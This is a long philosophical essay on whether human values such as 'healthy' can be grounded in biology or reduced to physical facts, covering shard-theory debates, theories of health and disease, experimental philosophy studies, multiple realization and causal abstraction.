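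Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly specify what many of our values are about. It is hard to find a learned concept, such as "tree", inside a trained neural network. He thinks the genome faces much the same difficulty with a human brain, because the concept of death probably won't form in a predictable place. So the genome couldn't contain an instruction to feel fear whenever the cells that represent death become active. It could wire in a reaction to something simpler, such as pain, and a child could learn to fear death from there. "Healthy" seems at least as hard to locate as "death", so on Turner's account people must largely learn to value health too.

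Critics have suggested ways around this difficulty. The genome might store a few crude examples of trees, which the grown brain could use to identify the cells that respond to them most strongly. Mechanisms for regulating hunger and avoiding danger also evolved long before complex brains. Genes could attach goals to the signals from these older mechanisms and leave the brain to learn which things are food. Miller's homeostatic mechanisms would then be important in forming values, but not in the way he proposes. A fall in glucose may make a man hungry, and hunger may make him want lunch, without his valuing any particular level of glucose.

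Miller's essay *The heritability of human values* uses genetics to criticise shard theory. In that theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed, people's values grow out of simple inborn rewards through learning. Miller argues that if differences in values are partly heritable, genes must have some influence on them. But mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, as Turner has pointed out, and natural selection is unlikely to have encoded mathematics in the genome. Genes could affect how well certain parts of the brain learn without specifying what those parts learn.

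Someone replying to *The heritability of human values* guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe our inborn reward system, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, compared with roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells, so it's hard to believe that genes list an adult's desires one by one. But we can't tell from the number of genes how much they specify, because a short program can produce complicated results.

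### Values learned through language

Beren Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) tries to explain how people come to care about concepts they have learned. Millidge proposes that the brain builds a world model, a representation of its surroundings, by learning to predict what it will sense, including what other people will say. A separate system learns from basic rewards such as food and water. Once a person has enough of these, they give her little guidance, and she relies on ideas about what she *should* do, which come mostly from her culture.

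These ideas gain their appeal partly by association. If a child keeps hearing "healthy" alongside words she already feels good about, her world model places it close to those words, and some of the good feeling spreads to it. According to Millidge, propaganda works the same way, and so does the bundling of unrelated political opinions into one ideology. He concludes that values are mainly linguistic concepts, only loosely tied to innate drives, and that it is a mistake to expect them to be consistent.

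Millidge calls his account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. It seems to fit fairness better than health. A baby who can't breathe struggles for air before she knows any words, and much of what adults mean by being healthy is being free of troubles like that. Millidge allows for such drives, but they may be more closely tied to the value of health than he suggests. "Healthy" probably combines an idea people learn from those around them with freedom from sensations they would dislike in any culture.

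### Defining human values by evolution

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley stays much closer to biology, proposing that AI systems define human values as the set of evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. His examples include liking flowers, honesty and temperatures around 75°F, so even a biological definition mostly covers what whole people enjoy or care about. He adds that these adaptations rank only some outcomes. They rank human extinction near the bottom, but may not determine how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion. He also admits that evolutionary psychology is immature and that much of it consists of plausible but untested hypotheses.

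One commenter objected that human values conflict too much to serve as a standard, since politics is largely a struggle between them. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only the values that the great majority of people share. The commenter also argued that deriving values from our evolutionary past leads to tribalism. Dearnaley agreed that it would on the savannah, but thinks that people who share a planet with nuclear weapons should count the whole species as their tribe. This is a sensible answer, but it depends on reasoning about present dangers, because our ancestors didn't evolve an instinct to care about eight billion people.

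Dearnaley again relies on reflection when he considers people whose evolved taste for sugar and fat gives them diabetes. He asks whether an AI should let them eat themselves to death, follow the tastes they would have if they had evolved for modern life, or develop better versions of the weight-loss drug Ozempic. He doesn't think evolutionary psychology can really answer this. If there is no easy fix, he wants the AI to discuss with people what they would choose if they knew more and thought faster.

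This resembles coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want under such idealized conditions. Another commenter pointed out that Dearnaley had presented his proposal as an alternative to Yudkowsky's. Dearnaley conceded that this was an oversimplification, but he still thinks evolutionary psychology gives an AI a firmer definition to start from.

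## Is "healthy" a biological fact or a value judgement?

A doctor who has promised to keep a patient healthy needs to know which bodily states count as healthy. The toy body with eight states came with a rule for this, but real bodies don't, and philosophers of medicine have argued since the 1970s about where such a rule could come from. Naturalists think biology supplies it, while normativists think that calling someone healthy or diseased is partly a judgement that their condition is good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* notes that anyone who trains doctors or regulates health insurance needs a standard for who is ill. The dispute also bears on the translation claim, because working out what "healthy" requires of a body is a scientific task if naturalists are right, whereas normativism implies that someone could know all of biology and still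 be unable to finish it.

### Boorse's biostatistical theory

The best-known naturalist is Christopher Boorse, whose biostatistical theory gives three steps for deciding whether a part of someone's body is healthy.

1. Choose the reference class, the group to compare her with. It consists of humans of her sex and roughly her age.
2. Identify the part's function, which is what parts of that type typically contribute to survival and reproduction in the reference class.
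3. Compare. The part is healthy if it performs its function at least as efficiently as is statistically typical for the class. Otherwise it is diseased.

A healthy person is then simply someone without a disease.

Kidneys, for example, help people survive by filtering waste from the blood. The figures below, in millilitres filtered per minute, are invented but roughly realistic. If "typical" meant at least average, about half of all kidneys would count as diseased, so here it means no more than two standard deviations below average. About 2% of women would then fall below the cutoff.

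| Reference class | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest healthy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women of about 40 | 100 | 15 | 100 − 2 × 15 = 70 |
| Women of about 75 | 75 | 15 | 75 − 2 × 15 = 45 |

On this theory, a woman whose kidneys filter 60 millilitres a minute has a disease if she is 40 but not if she is 75. If most women her age came to have much better kidneys, hers could become diseased without changing. Her health is therefore determined by her own body together with the bodies of the others in her reference class.

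Boorse's definition seems to support the translation claim only for a theoretical sense of "healthy". Someone with enough measurements could work out which filtering rates are healthy in that sense without asking anybody what they want. But according to *Health and Disease* (Varga, Latham and Machery, 2026), Boorse accepts that the everyday word "illness" carries a value judgement, and that doctors must add values to his concept of disease before it can guide treatment. A patient who says she wants to be healthy presumably wants that wish to guide her treatment. Her doctor could use Boorse's definition to work out which of her organs are diseased and still not know which ones she wants him to treat.

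Some brain lesions give people a passion for fine food. Ereshefsky (2009), in *Defining 'health' and 'disease'*, notes that a naturalist can insist that such a lesion is a disease whether or not anyone minds it. This is consistent, but a patient may want to be healthy and not want to lose that passion.

### Whom to compare her with

The philosopher Elselijn Kingma asked why Boorse's reference classes depend only on sex and age. Thorell (2023), in an article also called *Health and Disease*, retells the argument. On Boorse's account, an alcoholic's scarred liver is diseased when compared with the livers of other men his age, but it may be typical, and therefore healthy, when compared only with the livers of other alcoholics. Homosexuality counts as a disease if the classes ignore sexual orientation, because it lowers a person's chance of having children, but not if gay people are compared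 only with one another. Kingma argues that no fact of nature makes one set of classes the right one, so Boorse's choice must rest on a value judgement.

Boorse's definition offers a partial answer, because it requires the members of a reference class to share a "uniform functional design". Girls and old men belong to different classes because their bodies work differently, but heavy drinkers don't form a class of their own, since they start out with the same sort of liver as everyone else. The requirement therefore handles the case of the scarred liver fairly well.

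This only works if biologists can say what the human design is, and Ereshefsky doubts that they can. Taxonomists assign organisms to a species by ancestry, not by resemblance to a model specimen. Geneticists plot the traits that the same genes produce in different environments, without calling any of the results the natural one. Boorse replies that physiology textbooks describe natural functioning. But the philosopher Robert Wachbroit compares the heart in a textbook to the idealized objects in physics. The textbook heart gives researchers a starting point for modelling real hearts, most of which may differ from it.

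Ereshefsky also asks why functions should serve survival and reproduction in particular, when biologists study eating for pleasure and sex that can't produce children. Boorse replies that goals which reduce a person's biological fitness are ethical or welfare choices, not part of biology. He may be right, but a seventy-year-old who wants to stay healthy probably has such goals in mind rather than reproduction.

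### Common diseases and the cut-off

The kidney data give no reason to set the cut-off at two standard deviations rather than one. If it were one, the lowest healthy rate at age 40 would be 85 instead of 70, and about 16% of women would be classed as having diseased kidneys instead of 2%. Boorse has granted that the exact line is a convention, but he thinks this rarely matters because most diseases leave people far worse off than usual by any reasonable standard.

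It matters more when nearly everyone changes at once. If pollution halved every woman's filtering rate, the average at age 40 would fall to 50, the standard deviation to 7.5 and the lowest healthy rate to 35, so a woman who filtered 50 would count as healthy. If a drug instead added 10 to everyone's rate, a woman who had filtered 68 would filter 78, but the cut-off would rise from 70 to 80, so she would still count as diseased. The philosopher Peter Schwartz pointed out that with a purely statistical line, common conditions can't be diseases and no population can be entirely healthy.

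Tooth decay, gum inflammation and hardened arteries each affect most people at some age, but doctors still treat them as diseases. To cover them, Boorse added a clause to his definition under which environmentally caused limitations on functional ability are also diseases. The clause covers the polluted kidneys too, but to call their filtering rate a limitation, a doctor has to know how well they would work in cleaner surroundings, and she can't learn that from averages taken in the polluted population. The clause also doesn't resolve the case of the woman who took the drug.

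Other naturalists no longer draw the line between health and disease by statistics alone. Daniel Hausman holds that functioning poor enough to threaten an organism's goals is pathological, however common it is. He adds that doctors should assess functioning relative to environments in which the organism typically thrives. Schwartz proposes that the more severe a condition's negative consequences are, the larger the share of people who can count as diseased. He tries to keep values out of this definition by counting a consequence as negative if it significantly reduces an organism's ability to do something that has long been standard in its species.

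Kingma objects that healthy organisms sometimes have to suppress standard activities, as when women stop ovulating during pregnancy. She suspects that Schwartz would have to say which reductions are *bad*, and the translator would then need a value judgement to find out where dysfunction begins.

### Health as something good

The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a disease for much of the twentieth century, then stopped. Normativists argue that psychiatrists' values changed, not their knowledge. But if a disease is just a condition that people disvalue, we can't say that some nineteenth-century American doctors were mistaken about medicine when they claimed that slaves who tried to escape had a disease called drapetomania. We can only say that our values differ from theirs. Normativists also have trouble explaining why people who agree that alcoholism is bad disagree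 about whether it is a disease.

In Rachel Cooper's more careful version, a condition is a disease only if it is bad for the person who has it, the person is unlucky to have it, and doctors could potentially treat it. So a man who is infertile and longs for children has a disease, but a man who chose to have a vasectomy does not. Critics find it strange that someone could acquire a disease by changing his mind about having children. But a doctor who had promised to keep both men healthy would act sensibly by following Cooper's definition, since she would offer treatment to the man who wanted it.

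The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt starts from health instead of disease. He thinks a person is healthy if she can reach her vital goals, the ones she must reach to be at least minimally happy. More exactly, she must be able to *acquire* the abilities that these goals require. A woman who can't read because nobody taught her may be healthy, because she could learn. A woman with severe dyslexia is in poor health if she lives somewhere where people need to read to be minimally happy. An athlete who trains for years and never wins an Olympic medal isn't unhealthy, because the standard is only minimal happiness.

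Nordenfelt's account fits the content claim well, because two heart valves that leave a woman equally able to reach her vital goals leave her equally healthy. Translation then means finding out first what her vital goals are, which can't be learned from biology, and then what her body needs to reach them, which often can. The main difficulty is silent disease. A man with a dangerous tumour but no symptoms can pursue all his vital goals today, so he seems to count as healthy, although hardly anyone who wants to stay healthy would be content with his condition.

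The World Health Organization went further in 1948 when it defined health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being", and not just the absence of disease or infirmity. Critics usually complain that this is too broad. A recently widowed man is unhealthy by this standard even if all his organs work perfectly, and nearly everyone else is too, because well-being must be "complete". Varga and colleagues also point out that people sometimes give up health for well-being, as a smoker who enjoys cigarettes and knows the risks might, which makes no sense if the two are the same. Someone translating the WHO definition would also need to know about a person's friendships and work, and would have to decide what makes them go well.

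The Dutch movement Positive Health instead defines health as the ability to adapt and manage one's own life in the face of physical, emotional and social challenges. When researchers presented its core ideas to patients, doctors, policymakers and others, 30.9% agreed that the ideas were too broad and were about life rather than health, and 22.0% said that they saw health primarily as the absence of disease.

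### Dysfunction that does harm

Jerome Wakefield combines the two approaches. He holds that a condition is a disorder only if some internal mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do *and* this harms the person by the standards of her culture. By this definition, drapetomania is not a disorder because no internal mechanism had failed in the slaves, and the gourmet's lesion is not one because it does no harm. Because the culture's standards determine harm, not the individual's, a man in a literate society who can't learn to read because of a brain dysfunction has a disorder even if he has no interest in reading.

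The evolutionary condition excludes some cases that people may want doctors to treat. If the female orgasm is a by-product of selection for the male one, as the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has argued, then on Wakefield's account a woman who can't have orgasms has no dysfunction and therefore no disorder, however much it distresses her. Ereshefsky objects that this settles a question that should stay open.

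A translator applying Wakefield's definition would need evolutionary biology and something closer to anthropology. He would still be looking for facts, but the standards of harm he found would be the culture's, so a patient who disagreed with them could get a correct translation of "healthy" that she doesn't want.

### Values in the choice of definition

Kingma separates several places where values might enter a theory of health. Almost everyone accepts that they enter everyday talk about health. They might also be part of the core meaning of "disease", be needed to define dysfunction, or only influence which of several workable definitions a scientist adopts. Amoretti and Lalumera (2021) argue in *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* that if values aren't part of the concept and only play some other explanatory role, "disease" is no more value-laden than many other scientific concepts.

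Thorell builds on these distinctions with what she calls subjectively salient naturalism. She thinks a good scientific definition of health contains no value terms, and that the facts it describes would exist even if nobody cared about them. But scientists pick out those facts because they are interested in things like survival, not because nature sets them apart. She compares health to body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Everyone has a body mass index, whether or not anyone calculates it. Doctors use it because it helps them predict conditions such as diabetes, and it would be odd to claim that it marks a natural boundary.

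Thorell concedes most of Kingma's point about reference classes. She accepts that there may be several legitimate definitions of health, each with its own classes, and has herself separated health for survival from health for reproduction. But she doesn't think any definition will do, because a scientific concept has to help people explain and predict, which the ratio of a person's IQ to the length of her nose would not. She allows that homosexuality might count as a disease under a definition based on reproduction, but adds that this wouldn't make it bad or in need of treatment, and that scientists might do well to use a word other than "disease".

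If Thorell is right, translation is a purely scientific task once somebody has chosen a definition. But a scientist choosing one for a patient, like the physiologist with the toy body, can't tell from biology alone which one the patient has in mind. Scientific norms don't settle the choice either, because a definition that predicts survival very well may be wrong for a pianist who is mainly worried about her hands.

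Some philosophers still hope that biology contains standards of its own. John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths argue that an organism can't be in a pathological state unless something has gone wrong for it from a purely biological point of view, an idea called biological normativity. *Biological normativity* (2021) defends the idea against criticism by Schwartz, in the hope of reviving pure naturalism. But Varga and colleagues list the original proposal among theories that mix facts and values, and Matthewson and Griffiths accept that the concept of disease is partly evaluative when applied to humans. A translator could then use biology to identify which conditions are candidates for disease, but not which of them a patient would want to be free of.

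### How people use the words

Philosophers usually test these theories against their own sense of what counts as healthy, but some researchers have started asking other people. Somogy Varga and Andrew Latham told American participants about Mila, who is active and feels great. She has coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, but has never had symptoms because she never eats gluten. They also described Luca, who has no disease but is sedentary, with blood pressure, cholesterol and other readings all close to abnormal. In a second experiment, Mila had recently had diarrhoea and fatigue but could easily avoid gluten from then on. Varga and Latham repeated both experiments with medical students in Denmark.

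| Judgement | Public, no past symptoms | Public, past symptoms | Students, no past symptoms | Students, past symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mila is healthy | 82.1% | 73.6% | 91.7% | 68.2% |
| Luca is healthy | 82.8% | 76.4% | 65% | 73.4% |
| Mila is healthier than Luca | 76.2% | 68.9% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Most participants evidently didn't use "healthy" to mean free of disease, and neither did most of the future doctors. The comparison can't show why they preferred Mila, because she and Luca differ in both habits and test results. The students' answers about Luca are a reason not to read too much into small gaps, since Luca's description was the same in both experiments. People may also see coeliac disease as more like an allergy than a typical disease.

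A study by Reuter, Latham and Varga better isolates the effect of habits. Its participants read about Erica, who had gone six months without disease or symptoms. If she smoked, ate badly and didn't exercise, they tended to call her unhealthy, though not sick, even when the description said she was naturally immune to the consequences of her lifestyle. So for many people, a healthy life isn't only a means of avoiding disease. About a quarter of participants, however, called Erica healthy despite her habits.

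In *What does it mean to be healthy?*, Willemsen, Reuter and Varga tested the meaning of the bare sentence "Alex is healthy" by asking 715 people to rate how strongly it contradicted various other sentences, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (definitely).

| Added sentence | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Alex is dead | 8.39 |
| Alex has a disease | 6.45 |
| Alex is in a bad physical condition | 6.43 |
| Alex is not active, nor does Alex eat well | 5.33 |
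| Not all of Alex's bodily systems are functioning normally | 5.12 |
| Alex does not feel well | 4.05 |

The rating for disease seems to conflict with how people judged Mila. Perhaps people who read only that Alex has a disease imagined one that makes Alex ill, whereas they knew that Mila's was under control. The rating for abnormal functioning was barely above the midpoint, which is a problem for anyone who thinks Boorse is describing ordinary speech. Many people saw a clear contradiction in the sentence about inactivity and diet, and about as many saw none.

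The researchers suspected that "healthy" has more than one meaning, and tested this by varying who was speaking. When one doctor told another that a patient was healthy, participants inferred mainly that the patient had no disease. When one personal trainer told another that a client was healthy, participants put more weight on exercise and diet. Anyone asked to keep a person healthy, whether a doctor or an AI, would therefore need to know which meaning the person intended, which a physical examination wouldn't reveal.

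People use "disease" in a way that is closer to naturalism. Edouard Machery described islanders who grow up with purple eyes because of a mutation. He varied whether the condition impaired their sight, whether it affected one person in 20 or three in every four, and whether other islanders disliked it. Only the impairment made a significant difference to whether participants called it a disease. This supports Boorse on the irrelevance of social attitudes, but not the idea that a common condition can't be a disease. (A separate study found that people were less willing to call a heart condition a dysfunction when nearly everyone had it, so the evidence on this point is mixed.)

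Values seem to matter more when the condition is mental. Nearly all participants in another experiment agreed that an infertile man had a dysfunction, whether he was distressed about it or relieved that he wouldn't need a vasectomy. They were much more likely to say that a man's attention was dysfunctional if his ADHD stood in the way of his dream job than if it suited him. But the infertility story described misshapen sperm, whereas the ADHD story mentioned no faulty mechanism, so participants may have relied on the man's own opinion because they had little other information. *What is Mental Health and Disorder?* (2024) also found that the value a person attaches to her own condition affects whether others consider her mentally healthy.

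Some influences on these judgements don't belong in a definition. People were more likely to say that a man with erectile dysfunction or anxiety had a disease if the story portrayed him as evil. A system that learned the meaning of "disease" by imitating such answers would also be more likely to call a condition a disease when the person was portrayed as evil.

Doctors and patients may also mean different things by health. In the survey about Positive Health, every group agreed that bodily functions were part of health. Patients gave almost equal weight to other things, such as quality of life and taking part in society, while doctors and policymakers took a narrower, more biomedical view. A doctor who takes "I want to be healthy" to mean good test results may miss part of what her patient meant, even if she gets the biology right.

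### Describing the state and the value separately

Ereshefsky would keep "health" and "disease" in everyday speech but replace them in technical discussions of controversial cases with state descriptions and normative claims. State descriptions report a person's physical or psychological condition without calling it normal or functional, while normative claims make explicit whether people value that condition. For example, "her red blood cells are rupturing" is a state description, and "we want to prevent that" is a normative claim.

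He uses deafness to show the advantage. Some deaf people deny that they have a disease, and value their heightened other senses and their membership of the deaf community. They agree with the doctors who offer them cochlear implants that they can't hear, but disagree about whether that is bad. Arguing over the word "disease" hides this. The philosopher Germund Hesslow compares such arguments to a driver and a mechanic quarrelling over whether a slow car is defective, when the driver could just ask the mechanic to make it accelerate faster.

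Critics might object that medical descriptions are full of hidden values, as when biologists describe sperm as active and eggs as passive. Ereshefsky agrees, and claims only that his method makes values easier to spot.

His proposal shows why biology alone can't complete the translation, because it can supply state descriptions, but someone has to supply the normative claims. A patient can't do that from her test results alone. If her doctor reports that her kidneys filter 60 millilitres a minute, she won't know whether to mind until he tells her how that is likely to affect her life.

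## Can health be reduced to facts about cells and molecules?

A reductionist about health would say that doctors talk about a patient's life only for convenience, and that a complete enough description of her cells and molecules would let them drop the word "healthy" without losing anything. Philosophers have argued about such reductions since the 1960s, mostly using pain as their example, and computer scientists have more recently stated part of the argument mathematically.

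### One word, many kinds of body

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, set out what a reduction would take. Suppose it is a law that people in poor health tire easily. To reduce this to physics, a scientist would need three other laws:

- A person is in poor health if and only if her body is in physical state P₁.
- A person tires easily if and only if her body is in physical state P₂.
- Bodies in state P₁ go on to enter state P₂.

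Philosophers call the "if and only if" statements bridge laws, because they connect the vocabularies of two sciences. P₁ and P₂ must also be kinds, which for Fodor means roughly that they appear in the laws of physics.

Hilary Putnam had already argued in 1967 that psychology probably has no such bridge laws. In his paper, reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975), he argues against the view that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. If that view were true, a mammal, a reptile and an octopus in pain would all have to be in the same physical-chemical state, and no creature that can't feel pain could be in it. Putnam thought a single psychological word, such as "hungry", would refute the theory that every psychological state is a brain state if it applied to both mammals and octopuses but matched different brain states in each.

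He admitted that evolution might have arrived at the same brain state many times, just as he thought it had produced virtually identical eyes in octopuses and mammals. That example is doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Couch observed that the two eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light in different ways.

"Healthy" applies to even more living things than "hungry", since an oak can be healthy but not hungry. It's hard to think of any molecular state that healthy oaks and healthy octopuses share and that sick ones lack.

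Fodor's own example was Gresham's law, which is roughly that bad money drives out good, because people spend their debased coins and hoard the rest. The law covers payments made with wampum, dollar bills and cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description of all of them would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor imagined an immortal "econophysicist" compiling this list once history is over. Even then, it would include only the payments that happened, whereas a law also has to cover those that could have happened.

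Fodor accepted that every event in economics or psychology is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. In the same way, each healthy person's health could consist entirely of facts about her molecules even if there were no molecular formula for health in general. His argument therefore weakens the translation claim less than it may seem to. A doctor with one patient needs to know which states of that patient's body would count as healthy, and doesn't need a formula that also covers oaks.

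### Kim and the problem of jade

Jaegwon Kim thought Putnam's followers had overlooked what their argument implied for psychology. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they should no longer consider "jade is green" well confirmed. Jade is too mixed a category for observations of some pieces to support predictions about the rest.

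Pain may be just as mixed. Experiments showing that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious would give us little reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains work quite differently. Kim argued that if the long list of physical states is too varied to appear in laws, and pain is equivalent to that list, then pain must be too varied as well. He expected psychology to split into separate theories of human pain, reptile pain and so on.

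Medicine is a little like this. Cardiologists and dermatologists have different theories, and a trial showing that antibiotics cure bacterial pneumonia doesn't show that ill people in general should take them. But some generalizations hold across many kinds of illness. In 1997 Ellen Idler and Yael Benyamini reviewed 27 studies in which people rated their own overall health. In nearly all of the studies, these ratings helped predict who would die, even after the researchers allowed for other measures of health. "In poor health" therefore seems to be a more useful category for generalizing than "jade", at least among humans.

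Temperature is another example of a category that is useful even though different physical properties realize it. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. It is a different property in a solid and another in a plasma, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Physicists still treat temperature as a standard example of reduction, with a separate reduction for each kind of matter. Kim accepted local reductions of this sort. A kidney specialist could likewise work out what a healthy human kidney requires without doing the same for fish kidneys.

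Lawrence Shapiro questioned whether very different mechanisms do the same thing. Steel and aluminium corkscrews differ only in ways that don't affect how they pull corks, so he doesn't count them as different realizations. When two mechanisms do differ in relevant ways, he thinks any laws they share will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Heart valves are a good test of this. Metal and tissue valves both let blood through in one direction, but that similarity is uninteresting. Patients will care more about how they differ, because people with metal valves usually have to take blood thinners for life, while tissue valves tend to wear out sooner. The content claim covers only changes that preserve what the person values. Shapiro's argument suggests that such changes may be rarer in real medicine than they look, since a different mechanism usually has different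 side effects.

### Properties that hang together

Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) offers a position between a single formula and a mere list. Boyd thought that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, whose properties tend to occur together either because they support one another or because some underlying mechanism maintains them all. A member of the kind doesn't need every property. Biological species are the usual example, since a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger.

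Health seems to fit this description well. People who sleep well tend to have more energy, which makes it easier to exercise, and exercise strengthens the heart and helps them sleep. These links would explain why the word "healthy" is so informative even if healthy people don't all share a single property. Jadeite and nephrite aren't linked in this way, since finding one doesn't make you more likely to find the other. Clusters also have borderline cases, and so does health.

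But the features in a cluster can stop occurring together when someone acts on only one of them. A stimulant will give a tired man more energy and may also ruin his sleep. His energy was a good sign of his health only while it had its usual causes.

Boyd applied the same idea to moral goodness. He thought that human goods such as friendship, recreation and control over one's own life tend to support one another, and that goodness is defined by this cluster and whatever holds it together. Bloomfield, in *Of Goodness and Healthiness*, also uses health to argue that moral properties are no more suspect than other properties we take for granted.

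### Moore's open question

Boyd's proposal is a form of moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts. The classic objection comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone who knows that an experience is pleasant, or that it has any other natural property, can still sensibly ask whether it is good. By contrast, someone who knows that a man is a bachelor can't sensibly ask whether he is unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness isn't identical to any natural property.

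We can know that all of a woman's organs work as well as is typical and still ask whether she is healthy. If she is, we can also ask whether being healthy is good for her. A conscript who is sent to the front because he passed his medical may well wish he had failed it.

Putnam's paper contains a standard reply to such arguments. A cook can know that a stove is hot without knowing about molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. An open question shows only that two *concepts* differ, and two concepts can refer to the same property. Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth*, explains that Boyd's realism relies on definitions like "water is H₂O", which people discover by investigation rather than by thinking about what the words mean. If "good" had such a definition, Moore's question could feel open even though it had an answer.

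Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons revived the objection with a thought experiment. Imagine another planet where people use "good" to praise and recommend things, as we do, but where a different natural property guides their use of the word. Most of us would say that they disagree with us about what is good, whereas if their "water" were a different liquid from ours, we would say that they were talking about something else. The disagreement would be hard to explain if each planet's "good" named the property that guides its use.

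"Healthy" may resemble "water" more than "good" does. A doctor who calls someone healthy and a personal trainer who doesn't may just mean different things by the word, as experiments by Willemsen and colleagues suggest. If so, it may be possible to define each meaning in bodily terms. Chemists could discover what water is because people could show them samples of it, and a biologist would need to know which people a speaker counts as healthy. A bodily definition would still leave open whether health in that sense is good for the speaker.

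### Which level names the cause?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to produce the effect but no more specific than that. His example was a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When she pecks at a scarlet triangle, he held, the cause is that the triangle is red rather than that it is scarlet, because she would have pecked at a crimson one too. His argument challenges the assumption, which reductionists often make, that the most detailed description of an event must give its real cause.

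Christian List and Peter Menzies made a similar idea more precise. They say one thing makes a difference to another if, in situations much like the actual one, the second would occur whenever the first did and wouldn't occur without it. Suppose a woman gets breathless on the stairs because she is severely anaemic, meaning her blood contains far too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Her haemoglobin level is 70 grams per litre, about half the usual amount.

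| Possible cause | If it were present | If it were absent |
|---|---|---|
| Poor health | She might not be breathless, because she could have an ulcer instead | She wouldn't be breathless |
| Severe anaemia | She would be breathless | She wouldn't be breathless |
| A reading of exactly 70 | She would be breathless | She probably still would be, because it might be 71 |

Only severe anaemia meets both conditions. "Poor health" is too coarse to be the cause and the exact reading is too fine.

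The right level of description depends on the effect, though. If iron tablets cure her, the best explanation is that she was short of iron, which is more specific than anaemia because anaemia has other causes. A doctor who wants to predict how many stairs she can climb would do better with the exact reading. Elliott Sober similarly thinks that science aims at depth as well as breadth, and that no objective rule makes a general explanation better than a detailed one. So proportionality can only show which description suits a particular effect, not that health is a better description of a person than her molecules are.

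### Intervening before or after abstracting

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical test of whether a coarse description is good enough for causal reasoning. Its causal models have variables, equations that relate them, random influences and a list of allowed interventions. An intervention sets a variable to some value, regardless of its usual causes.

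To compare a detailed model with a coarse one, we need two maps. The map τ (tau) turns each detailed state into a coarse state, as when it turns the motions of 10²² gas molecules into a temperature and a pressure. The map ω (omega) turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one. If X stands for the detailed variables and Y for the coarse ones, the coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one only if, for every allowed intervention i,

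P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i)))

We can intervene on the detailed model and then abstract, or abstract first and then intervene on the coarse model. If both orders always give the same probabilities, an engineer who heats a gas can reason directly about its temperature and pressure and ignore the molecules.

The definition has two further conditions. First, every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that the coarse model doesn't include treatments that nobody could carry out. Second, if a doctor can add one treatment to another in the detailed model, she must be able to do the same in the coarse one. Without this second condition, the coarse model could represent an untreated patient as treated.

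Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern thought this definition was too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between two models. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) they proposed a series of stricter definitions. The strictest, constructive abstraction, requires each coarse variable to summarize a separate group of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) illustrates it with Beckers and Halpern's example of a model of individual voters that becomes a model of three groups of voters.

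Organs roughly satisfy this requirement, since few cells belong to two organs. Words that describe a whole person mostly don't. For example, "healthy", "fit" and "rested" all depend on many of the same cells, so a model with all three as variables couldn't be a constructive abstraction of a model of cells.

### The effect of setting total cholesterol

Total cholesterol fails the test in an instructive way. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, of which the best known are LDL and HDL. In a hypothetical example, Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, suppose that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. (Later drug trials have cast doubt on whether raising HDL protects people, but the logic of the example doesn't depend on it.) Their figures were as follows:

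| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so about 48% of the population has heart disease, as do about 61% of people with medium total cholesterol. If a doctor brings a patient's total to medium, the patient's risk becomes either 10% or 80%, depending on how the doctor does it, though an observer might conclude from the population figures that a medium total is dangerous.

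Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomized trial wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. A trial of one diet would give a clear result, but it wouldn't show that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol could do the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues think this is why early experiments on diet and cholesterol contradicted one another.

The problem is easier to see in an equation. Let L and H be the amounts of LDL and HDL, let the total be T = L + H, and suppose that a person's risk of heart disease, in percent, is

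risk = 10 + 0.1L − 0.2H

These coefficients are invented. A person with L = 100 and H = 50 has a risk of 10 + 10 − 10 = 10%. One with L = 120 and H = 30 has a risk of 10 + 12 − 6 = 16%. The total is 150 in both cases, so the instruction "set T to 150" has no single effect on risk. Replacing L with T − H shows why:

risk = 10 + 0.1T − 0.3H

Even when we know T, we still need to know H.

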